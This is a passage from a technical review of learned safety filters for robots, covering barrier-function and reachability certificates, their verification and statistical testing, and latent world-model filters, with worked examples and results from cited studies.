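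After training, the filter no longer needs a dynamics model. It looks for the command closest to the desired one for which $Q$, under the worst disturbance, stays above a fixed fraction of the current value. Searching for the worst disturbance at every step would take too long, so another network estimates it.

Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary could push anywhere on the robot's torso with a force of up to 50 newtons, and a run failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The robot stayed safe in all 50 runs with this method, compared with 38% of runs with a least-restrictive filter and 16% without a filter.

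However, the test favours the new filter, because the adversary in all the runs was the same network that the filter uses to predict the worst push. Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against disturbance policies close to that one. Even against this adversary, 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

A filter can pass a small test even if its certificate is invalid. In the pendulum experiment by Oh and colleagues, three filters each passed 20 out of 20 runs against a worst-case disturbance computed for that filter. One of the three used a certificate that they themselves describe as invalid under the motor's limits.

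### Training on violations of the barrier condition

A *neural CBF* is a network $h$ trained directly to satisfy the CBF conditions. A typical loss function penalises positive values of $h$ at failure states, negative values at states labelled safe, and any state where no allowed command keeps $h$ from falling too fast.

If an engineer labels every cart state with a positive gap to the wall as safe, the training set includes a cart 1 metre from the wall at 4 m/s, which is certain to crash. No function can then satisfy all the conditions, and training can only reduce some violations by increasing others.

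Kim and colleagues compared their networks with a neural CBF for the three cars. For the neural CBF, they labelled a state as safe if every pair of cars was at least 20 centimetres further apart than the collision distance. Two cars facing each other just beyond that limit can't turn fast enough to avoid a crash, so some of the labels were wrong. This may partly explain the neural CBF's poor results.

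They then drove three small wheeled robots for five minutes per setting, with a camera system measuring the positions:

| Filter | Collisions at $\gamma$ = 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 104 |
| Neural CBF | 13 / 21 / 30 | 70 / 98 / 80 |
| Exact grid certificate for the nearest pair | 0 / 1 / 11 | 27 / 103 / 122 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 / 2 / 9 | 63 / 146 / 153 |

The learned certificate was about as safe as the exact pairwise certificate and let the robots reach more goals. But 12 collisions in 15 minutes is a poor record for a safety filter. Seven of them happened outside the two-metre square on which the network was trained. The certificate also covers only the next second, while each trial lasted a minute, so a later collision may already be unavoidable from a state that is safe for one second.

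### Small errors in value, large errors in slope

A network can match a certificate's values closely and still be useless in a CBF filter, which relies on the slope. Suppose training leaves a ripple in the cart's certificate:

$$\tilde h = p - \frac{v^2}{4} + 0.1\sin(50p).$$

The values are off by at most 10 centimetres. But the slope in $p$, which should be 1, is now $1 + 5\cos(50p)$, and it swings between $-4$ and $6$ every 12.6 centimetres. With $s$ for this slope and a rate of 1 per second, the filter requires

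$$u \le 2\left(\frac{\tilde h}{v} - s\right).$$

For a cart 4.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, the correct slope gives an acceleration limit of $-1.75$ m/s², close to full braking. Where the slope is 6, the filter requires braking at 11.75 m/s², which is impossible. Where it is $-4$, the filter accepts any acceleration up to 8.25 m/s², because according to the certificate the cart becomes safer as it approaches the wall.

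Suppose the controller always demands full acceleration and the filter brakes fully whenever its optimization program has no solution. Near this state, the filter allows full acceleration over about 38% of the distance and brakes fully over about 49%. The acceleration and braking nearly cancel, and the cart hits the wall at roughly 3.6 m/s.

With the same ripple, a least-restrictive filter would still stop the cart in time if it switched to full braking as soon as $\tilde h$ dropped to 0.1, because the true margin is never negative at the switch. The filter uses the slope only to choose the safest command, and this ripple doesn't affect the slope in $v$. With a ripple of $0.1\sin(50v)$, however, the learned slope in $v$ would range from about $-7$ to $3$ near 4 m/s, where the true slope is about $-2$. The filter would choose full acceleration as the safest command wherever the learned slope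 was positive.

This is a good reason to train on the residual, which contains the slopes. At 4 m/s, the ripple in $p$ produces residuals of up to 20, although the values are off by only 0.1. But training minimises an average over random samples, which can be small even when the slope is badly wrong in a narrow region.

The usual correction also doesn't fix errors in the learned function's slope. Kim and colleagues lower the function by a constant $\delta$, chosen from simulations, and note that this leaves its gradient unchanged. For the rippled cart, a $\delta$ of 0.1 would tighten the limit on the command by only 0.05 m/s².

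Their simulations of the three cars show a difference that fits this explanation. When the cars simply followed the safest command according to the network, no run that started in the learned safe set ended in a collision. With the CBF filter and a goal-seeking controller, 0.8% to 2.2% of all runs did, depending on the rate. Lowering the function removed these collisions too, at the price of wrongly rejecting the starting state in 7% to 16% of runs. (The percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 runs per setting, so a failure rate of half a percent could have gone unnoticed.)

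### Exact checks for networks with flat pieces

The barrier condition can be proved for networks of *ReLU* neurons, a common type. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's graph therefore consists of pieces joined at kinks, with the same neurons active throughout each piece. Because the slope is constant on each piece, an optimisation program can check whether any state there violates the condition. By Nagumo's theorem, only the pieces that cross the boundary of the safe set need checking.

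The kinks need their own check. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with unlimited control:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 5x_2, \qquad h = 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|.$$

The safe set is a diamond, and the state leaves it at the top corner, where $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, because there it moves upwards at a rate of 5 whatever the command. A check of the four flat sides alone misses this, because on each side the command affects $h$, and a large enough command keeps $h$ from falling. The filter has to push left just to the right of the corner and push right just to the left of it, so no single command at the corner satisfies both sides.

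The method divides the state space into boxes, discards those that the boundary cannot cross, and lists the possible patterns of active neurons in the rest. It then solves an optimisation problem for each piece and for each place where pieces meet. Where pieces meet, some command must keep the state on one of the adjoining pieces without lowering $h$.

General-purpose solvers had verified only tiny networks. In the same tests, one of them verified a two-variable certificate with 32 neurons in 1.3 seconds but had not finished one with 64 neurons after three hours. The 2023 method took 2 seconds for 64 neurons. Its weakness is the number of pieces, which reached 207,405 for a spacecraft with six state variables and a network with three layers of 32 neurons.

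*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of pieces on the boundary during training. Its loss function has an extra term that grows when neighbouring states near the boundary activate different neurons. For one spacecraft network, this cut the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 without reducing the share of the safe region that the certificate covers. The verifier starts from one boundary piece, moves outwards to its neighbours, and tries quick sufficient tests before slower exact ones. If it finds a violation, the state where it occurs is added to the training data.

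*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the condition for systems without a free command, $\dot x = f(x)$, such as those whose controller is already fixed. The direction of motion at a corner is then a single known vector. If that vector passes the test on every full-sized piece that meets there, the corner is safe, so the program doesn't have to check combinations of pieces. The simplification doesn't carry over to a filter that still has to choose its command, as the diamond shows.

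| Method | State variables | Hidden layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | 2 of 512 neurons | 10 minutes |
| | 3 | 2 of 64 | 3.3 hours |
| | 6 | 3 of 32 | 3.9 hours |
| SEEV, 2024 | 2 | 2 of 512 | 3.3 seconds |
| | 6 | 4 of 8 | 1 minute |
| | 8 | 4 of 16 | 22 seconds |
| Ren and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2 of 96 | 5.5 hours |
| | 6 | 2 of 12 | 8.6 hours |

The rows come from different systems and differently trained networks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Ren and colleagues compared their method only with the 2023 method, which was slower in nearly every case and ran out of memory in several.

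The 2025 method can also prove a certificate wrong by finding a boundary state from which the system leaves the set. Ren and colleagues call it the first method to do this for ReLU certificates, which seems overstated, since SEEV also returns counterexamples. Their results are still the best argument for checking certificates, because 17 of the 24 trained certificates were correct and 7 were not.

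None of this extends to the networks for nine variables. The largest six-variable network in the table has about 2,400 parameters, while a network like the one for the three cars has more than half a million. That network is also built from sines, so it has no linear pieces as a ReLU network does. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues still described exact verification of networks without ReLU's structure as an open problem.

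### Checking by simulation

For larger networks, engineers instead use the sampling test described earlier, simulating the learned safest policy from random states in the learned safe set. The test's condition $(1-\epsilon)^N \le \beta$ requires about 13,800 runs without a failure for an unsafe fraction $\epsilon$ of 0.1% and a $\beta$ of $10^{-6}$. That is less than five times the number needed for 95% confidence, so there is little reason to accept a larger $\beta$.

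A freshly trained certificate usually fails such a test. Lin and Bansal (2022) raise the threshold for counting a state as safe until the certificate passes. They simulate a batch of states that the network marks as safe, find the failed state with the highest learned value $\delta$, and then count only states above $\delta$ as safe. They repeat this with fresh samples until no state in a batch fails. To show that the method also works on a poor fit, they stopped training a network for one steered car after 8,000 rounds instead of the usual 100,000. The procedure ended after four batches of 75,683 runs, with $\delta = 0.37$. The margin in this example is a distance in metres, so the correction is 37 centimetres, which is larger than the obstacle's 25-centimetre radius.

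A single failure with a high learned value can remove most of the safe set, so Lin and Bansal's 2023 version tolerates some failures. They simulated 3,684,118 states for the three cars. When they allowed no failures in the sample, they certified a set that was at least 99.999% safe. Lowering that level to 99.974% enlarged the set by 45%. They also prove that conformal prediction, which many researchers regarded as a separate technique, leads to the same inequality.

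The theorem applies to a set chosen before the test, but in practice engineers try many thresholds on the same samples. This hardly matters with Lin and Bansal's $\beta$ of $10^{-16}$, because trying a thousand thresholds raises the chance of a false claim to at most $10^{-13}$.

The simulated scores can also improve the network's fit. Lin and Bansal retrain the network to predict the score its own policy achieves, weighting errors on the cautious side a thousandth as much as other errors. For a landing rocket with six state variables, this enlarged the set that is at least 99.99% safe by almost 10%. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, only the retrained network yielded a certifiable set at that level.

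### What a clean test leaves out

$\epsilon$ describes the sampled states rather than the states a filter visits, which tend to lie near the boundary. Suppose engineers test the cart by sampling uniformly from the safe states with gaps of up to 20 metres and speeds of up to 5 m/s. If 0.1% of these states are bad, they could fill a strip 18 centimetres wide along the boundary at all speeds from 3.5 to 4 m/s.

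Engineers could instead draw the test states from runs with the filter in place. The result would cover the states the filtered system reaches, but only for that controller and those starting conditions. That loses much of the advantage of a safety filter, which is supposed to work for any controller. Even then, testing the learned policy would provide little evidence about a CBF filter, because the filter passes different commands and relies on slopes that are not directly tested.

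Lin and Bansal's simulations contain no disturbance, and they left worst-case disturbances to future work. To test for these, at least one run has to include the worst disturbance, which nobody knows without solving the game, and a trained adversary may miss it. If the cart's adversary has learned to push at only 0.3 m/s² when 0.5 is possible, every run that starts at 4 m/s with at least 4.71 metres of room will succeed, although the cart needs 5.33 metres against the strongest push. Oh and colleagues' adversarial training supplies stronger opponents, but they leave verifying the result to separate methods.

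Random disturbances are easier to sample. If each run uses a fresh starting state and a fresh sequence of disturbances from the right distribution, the same formula bounds the average failure probability over starting states. An average of 0.1% can mean that runs from every state have a 0.1% chance of failing, or that runs always fail from one state in a thousand and never from the rest.

Proving a certificate, however, is harder with random disturbances. A supermartingale condition has to hold throughout the set, so it is not enough to check the boundary, as the exact methods do. ReLU networks add another difficulty in continuous time. The second derivative is zero on each linear piece, so Itô's correction vanishes there. The noise affects the average only at the kinks between pieces, through a local time term that a check of the pieces alone would miss. The proof of Clark's refuted theorem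 omits the same term.

Researchers have verified neural barriers for random systems, but only for small ones. The neural barrier in the comparison by Mazouz and colleagues covered two state variables and took an hour. A 2024 method by Tayal and colleagues trains a CBF for a stochastic environment and uses Lipschitz constants to prove that its conditions hold between samples. Zhang and colleagues object that such proofs need samples too dense to be practical. For example, suppose a condition holds by a margin of 0.05 at every sample and changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. The proof then requires every state to lie within 0.01 of a sample. If each variable has a range of 10, this takes about half a million samples for two variables and more than $10^{18}$ for six.

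### Repair during operation

A certificate that was correct before deployment can become wrong when a new obstacle appears or the wind picks up. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, represent an approximate certificate on a grid and correct it with reachability updates while the robot moves.

Their faster method, HJ-Patch, checks only grid points near the boundary of the safe set. It lowers the value at a point only if the best command cannot keep that value from falling under the worst disturbance. When a value changes, it checks the neighbouring points next. It can skip points that a network verifier has already proved safe, so it can complete a partial exact verification.

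Because values never rise, the set of wrongly approved states can only shrink from one step to the next. The ordinary update, which Tonkens and Herbert used in 2022, lacks this property, so an error in the cart's certificate could temporarily spread to nearby states. However, HJ-Patch can't enlarge a set that starts out smaller than necessary. To do that, Tonkens and colleagues offer a variant of the ordinary update that shrinks the set until it is safe before letting it grow.

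The tests used a simulated wheeled robot with four state variables that discovered obstacles as they came within range of its sensor. The filter ran 50 times a second and typically received a new certificate one to three times a second. Solving the reachability problem from scratch was too slow, and the robot crashed. It also crashed when the filter combined one certificate per obstacle, because a command that avoids one obstacle may lead into the next. With HJ-Patch on an ordinary processor, nine of ten runs were safe. The robot collided in the tenth, possibly because of a logged delay in passing two successive updates to the filter. The global update needed a graphics processor to keep up.

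The guarantees hold if the environment stays fixed while the updates converge. If an obstacle appears so close that the robot can no longer avoid it, a corrected certificate will mark the state as unsafe but can't prevent the crash. The grid also reintroduces the limit of about six state variables, so this kind of repair can't be used for the three cars or the four-legged robot.

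## Learned policies, models and perception behind a safety filter

Even a thoroughly checked certificate works alongside other learned parts: the policy whose commands it screens, the dynamics model it is based on, and often a network that interprets camera images. A sound filter can compensate only for errors in the policy.

### What a filter costs the policy

A filter's guarantee holds for any policy, which is the main argument for filtering, but the policy's performance depends on the filter. Many researchers have assumed that filtering slows learning and limits what a policy can achieve. Earlier studies also found that a policy trained without regard to its filter may keep issuing commands that the filter overrides, which causes chattering.

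*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce performance in the long run. Its *perfect filter* replaces any command that could take the system out of the largest safe set and leaves every other command unchanged. During training, the learner treats the filter as part of the environment, so each command receives the reward for the command the filter outputs. The system then stays in the safe set throughout training, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics and bounded, discounted rewards also converges on the filtered problem. An optimal policy for the filtered problem, run behind the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

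The proof of that last claim has two steps. A perfect filter never changes the commands of a safe policy, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. Whatever a policy commands, the filtered system behaves as it would under some safe policy, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy.

The theorem makes its comparison only with the best safe policy and doesn't cover how long learning takes. It also requires safety to be certain, so if the cart's random pushes have a normal distribution, no set of states is safe in this sense. If the filter enforces a smaller safe set, the same argument guarantees only the best reward among policies that stay inside that set.

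A policy trained this way may be useless without its filter. Suppose the reward is higher the sooner the cart stops at the wall. The fastest way to do this is to accelerate fully up to the stopping curve and then brake fully. Behind a least-restrictive filter, a policy can achieve this by always demanding full acceleration, because the filter does the braking. The policy never has to learn to brake, so without the filter it drives the cart into the wall on every trip.

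Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task the car drives past four pillars to a goal, and in the other it circles as fast as it can inside a square wall. One filter used a learned value function. The other simulated each proposed command followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the command only if the car ended up in a known safe state, such as a standstill. With the simulating filter, all five training runs per task had no violations, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. The value-function filter allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The simulating filter's result depends on a simulation that matches the car exactly, and it covers only the training of the task policy, not the training of the filter's own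 networks.

### Human drivers behind a filter

People can come to rely on a filter too. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) put 83 people in a racing simulator on the Silverstone circuit, with one opponent to overtake. The researchers had trained a $Q$ network for more than three weeks; it was like the one for the four-legged robot, but without a disturbance input. Of the drivers, 29 had a least-restrictive filter, 29 had a smoother filter, and 25 had none. The smoother filter searches for the smallest change to the driver's command that keeps $Q$ at 70% or more of its highest value in the current state.

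Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes knowing only that they might get help, then for five more minutes without help.

Drivers with the smoother filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers without a filter. This filter acted more often than the least-restrictive one (30.3% of the time against 19.7%) but changed the commands less (by 0.184 on average against 0.305, where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1). Its drivers also reported more control and a smoother ride. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

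The smoother filter did not significantly reduce collisions with the other car either. Oh and colleagues had not trained it against a hostile opponent, because such an opponent could swerve into the driver at any time, and a filter that guarded against this would rule out overtaking. They also had to restrict the filter's search to commands between the driver's command and the network's safest one, because searching all commands gave poor safety. They attributed this to errors in the learned $Q$.

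The evidence that drivers came to rely on the filters is weak. In the last session both assisted groups got slower, while the unassisted group kept improving and ended slightly ahead. None of these differences was significant, and ten minutes is a short time to form a habit.

### From a learned model to a disturbance set

When engineers correct a physics model $f_0$ with data, the learned part $g$ is called the residual:

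$$x_{k+1} = f_0(x_k,u_k) + g(x_k,u_k) + \text{noise}.$$

A common tool for this is the *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the values of $g$ at any set of points as jointly normal. A *kernel* $\kappa(z,z')$ gives the covariance between the values at $z$ and $z'$, where each $z$ is a state together with a command. Given measured residuals $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate at a new point and its variance are

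$$\mu(z) = k^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(z) = \kappa(z,z) - k^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the kernel values between pairs of measured points, the vector $k$ contains those between $z$ and each measured point, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The value of $s$ is small near the data and returns to its starting value far from them.

To build a certificate, the engineer adds $\mu$ to the model and treats the remaining error as a disturbance of size at most $\beta s(z)$, for example with $\beta = 3$. The Hamilton-Jacobi game or the robust CBF then works as before, with a disturbance set that is narrow where data are plentiful and wide elsewhere.

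This bound depends heavily on the kernel. The formula for $s^2$ uses the measurement locations but not the measured values $y$, so data can contradict the model without widening the band. Schoellig and colleagues give the example of a car on regularly wavy ground, with no height measurements along one stretch. A model built from waves of the right length predicts the missing stretch well, but one with the wrong waves or kernel settings can produce a narrow band around a wrong curve.

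The formula also assumes independent, normally distributed measurement noise. The game requires the band to hold at every state the machine may visit. A band that holds with 99.7% probability at each state separately will fail at one or more of them with probability well above 0.3%, so $\beta$ must be larger.

Neural networks have no comparable formula. For common types of neuron, the product of the norms of a network's weight matrices limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. If the true residual's rate of change also has a known limit, the network's error between two measured points is bounded, but usually loosely.

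### Noise and ignorance

A model's prediction can be wrong because the motion is random (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because there is too little data (*epistemic* uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data.

Suppose the cart's brakes differ from 2 m/s² by an unknown constant. Before any test, the engineers' uncertainty about this constant has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². They then measure the deceleration every tenth of a second, while random pushes disturb each reading with a standard deviation of 1/6 m/s². After $n$ readings, the standard deviation of the constant is $(1/0.3^2 + 36n)^{-1/2}$. At 4 m/s, each 0.1 m/s² of error in the brakes changes the stopping distance by about 20 centimetres:

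| Readings | Uncertainty about the brakes | Its effect on the stopping distance | Effect of the random pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 m/s² | 60 cm | 8.6 cm |
| 1 | 0.15 m/s² | 29 cm | 8.6 cm |
| 10 | 0.05 m/s² | 10 cm | 8.6 cm |
| 100 | 0.02 m/s² | 3 cm | 8.6 cm |

After one reading, the uncertainty about the brakes is slightly smaller than a typical push but has more than three times the effect on the stop, because an error in the brakes, like the constant slope in the earlier example, does not average out. Schoellig and colleagues note that methods for predicting several steps ahead with a Gaussian process sometimes neglect the correlation between successive errors. For the untested cart, neglecting it would give about 15 centimetres instead of 60.

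A worst-case filter avoids this mistake because the disturbance in its game can stay constant. If the filter covers three standard deviations of the brake error and ignores the pushes, the untested cart needs 7.27 metres to stop from 4 m/s. After 100 readings that confirm the braking estimate of 2 m/s², it needs 4.10 metres.

### Checking the model during operation

Engineers can also compare the model with measurements while the machine runs. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues proposed this in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2018). They computed a Hamilton-Jacobi certificate from the error band of a Gaussian process and made the filter intervene earlier when measurements made the band less credible.

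This can work because the band only has to be right on the boundary of the set the filter protects. Take the cart's certificate for pushes of up to 0.5 m/s², $V = p - v^2/3$, and suppose a ramp in the last metre before the wall pushes harder than that. If the filter switches to the safest command at $V = 1$ instead of $V = 0$, the cart never reaches the ramp, because $V$ is never larger than the gap. The model is then right everywhere on the new boundary, even though it is still wrong about the ramp. But the correction may come too late if $V$ is already below 1 when the ramp is detected.

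### Reachability inside a world model

For some dangers, nobody can write down the state or the failure set. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the example of a robot arm that must lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The cameras can't see the sweets inside the bag, and no simulator reproduces them well.

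Their *latent safety filter* relies on a *world model*, a set of networks trained on recordings of the robot. An encoder compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers $z$, the *latent state*. Another network predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and the command $u$. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on images that people have labelled as failures or not, takes the place of the margin function. Reinforcement learning then approximates the solution of

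$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_u\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

using predicted motion instead of real trials. Where the world model is random, the average makes $V$ neither a worst-case margin nor a probability of staying safe.

Nakamura and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car whose true safe set they could compute. They started the car in 250 states from which it could stay safe only with the right manoeuvre. The filter's policy, working from images, kept the car safe in 240 cases, and the same method kept it safe in 246 when given the true state instead.

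The Skittles data consisted of 1,000 runs of random motion, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter. With the filter it spilled in 4, losing only one sweet in three of those. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

A filter of this kind covers only the failures labeled in its training data. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify a failure at run time with an image and treats every sufficiently similar latent state as a failure.

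### Safe predictions for unfamiliar inputs

The Skittles filter also prevented spills with bags of other colours and on a table covered with black cloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags much like the Skittles bags, but the part that predicts motion had not been trained on how the new bags behave.

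Missing training data can make such a filter too cautious or too optimistic. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter rejected states from which the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. Leaving hazards out of the data is more dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the predicted path led into that region, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place instead.

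It doesn't help to ask whether the predicted state looks familiar, because it does. Seo and colleagues instead test the step that led to it. They train several networks $f_1,\dots,f_K$ to predict the distribution of the next latent state and measure their disagreement:

$$D(z,u) = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k f_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_k H(f_k).$$

$H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $D$ is zero, which indicates that the uncertainty comes from noise. If each predicts a different narrow distribution, the first term is much larger, which indicates that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The reachability computation counts any step with $D$ above a threshold as a failure, so the safe policy also avoids steps where the networks disagree too much.

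They simulated an arm that has to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter, no uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Avoids noise and ignorance alike | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Avoids ignorance, measured by $D$ | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Treating noise as a danger prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 command sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the older one.

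Conformal prediction sets the threshold from recordings of familiar situations. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses.

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch on which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle. Their filter instead measures the prediction error, which is the distance between each predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. It then evaluates a command by the lowest $V$ within a radius $q_t$ of the predicted state.

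The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*. At each step, $q_t$ is the error that a fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors did not exceed, and

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss therefore widens the radius. Whatever the sequence of errors, the share of misses after $T$ steps differs from the target $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}+\lambda)/(\lambda T)$.

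With the settings Cao and Bansal used, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, this is $17/T$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the first 21 steps. They also cap the radius, which weakens the guarantee further. For a ten-second run of their robot at 15 steps a second, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of the steps. The robot could fail in those steps, and Cao and Bansal say that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

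The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In 480 runs, a real robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received images two-thirds of a second old, the method rescued twice as many of the failing throws as the best competing filter. However, it can widen the radius only after a prediction has gone wrong.

### What the encoder discards

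No filter can distinguish two states that the encoder maps to the same latent state. Suppose the cart's encoder outputs the gap but not the speed, and the cart is equally likely to have any gap up to 10 metres and any speed up to 5 m/s. At every gap below 6.25 metres, some speeds are too high for the cart to stop in time. A filter that never approves an unsafe state must therefore reject every state with a gap below 6.25 metres, including about 53% of all safe states.

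*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) estimates from recorded data how much safe behavior a filter must refuse. The paper groups similar latent states and commands into cells and defines the *overlap* as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To refuse every recorded unsafe transition, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least this share of the safe ones. The overlap depends on cell size and would be zero if each cell held only one transition, so it is useful mainly for comparing encoders.

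In a navigation task with camera images, Mootz and colleagues compared three designs: a safety classifier on top of the planner's world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. At the same permitted miss rate, its filter refused the fewest safe commands and let the robot reach the most goals. A second encoder can recover information that the first one discards, but only if the images contain it.

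### How a filter changes its own data

Mootz and colleagues also use conformal prediction to set the filter's threshold, so that it accepts an unsafe command with probability at most $\delta$. This guarantee requires the unsafe commands in operation to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. As with estimation errors, the filter can break this condition.

Suppose 90% of the unsafe commands in the cart's calibration data overshoot the stopping curve by a wide margin, and the filter catches all of them. The other 10% overshoot by a few centimetres, and the filter misses one in ten of those, so its overall miss rate is 1%. In operation, the filter slows the cart early and keeps it close to the curve, where nearly every unsafe command overshoots by only a few centimetres. The miss rate rises to close to 10%, although the network and threshold haven't changed. If misses are independent,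 the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe commands gets through rises from 18% to 88%.

Cao and Bansal note that recordings made without a filter may contain no recovery manoeuvres, in which case the size of the model's errors during those manoeuvres is unknown. Retraining the policy shifts the data again. For example, a policy that has learned to apply full acceleration at all times proposes far more unsafe commands than the policy that produced the calibration data.

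A safety filter's worst-case guarantees hold for any policy, but most statistical guarantees need new calibration data whenever the filter or the policy changes. A disturbance bound that is correct at every state needs no recalibration, because it holds wherever the filter and the policy take the machine.
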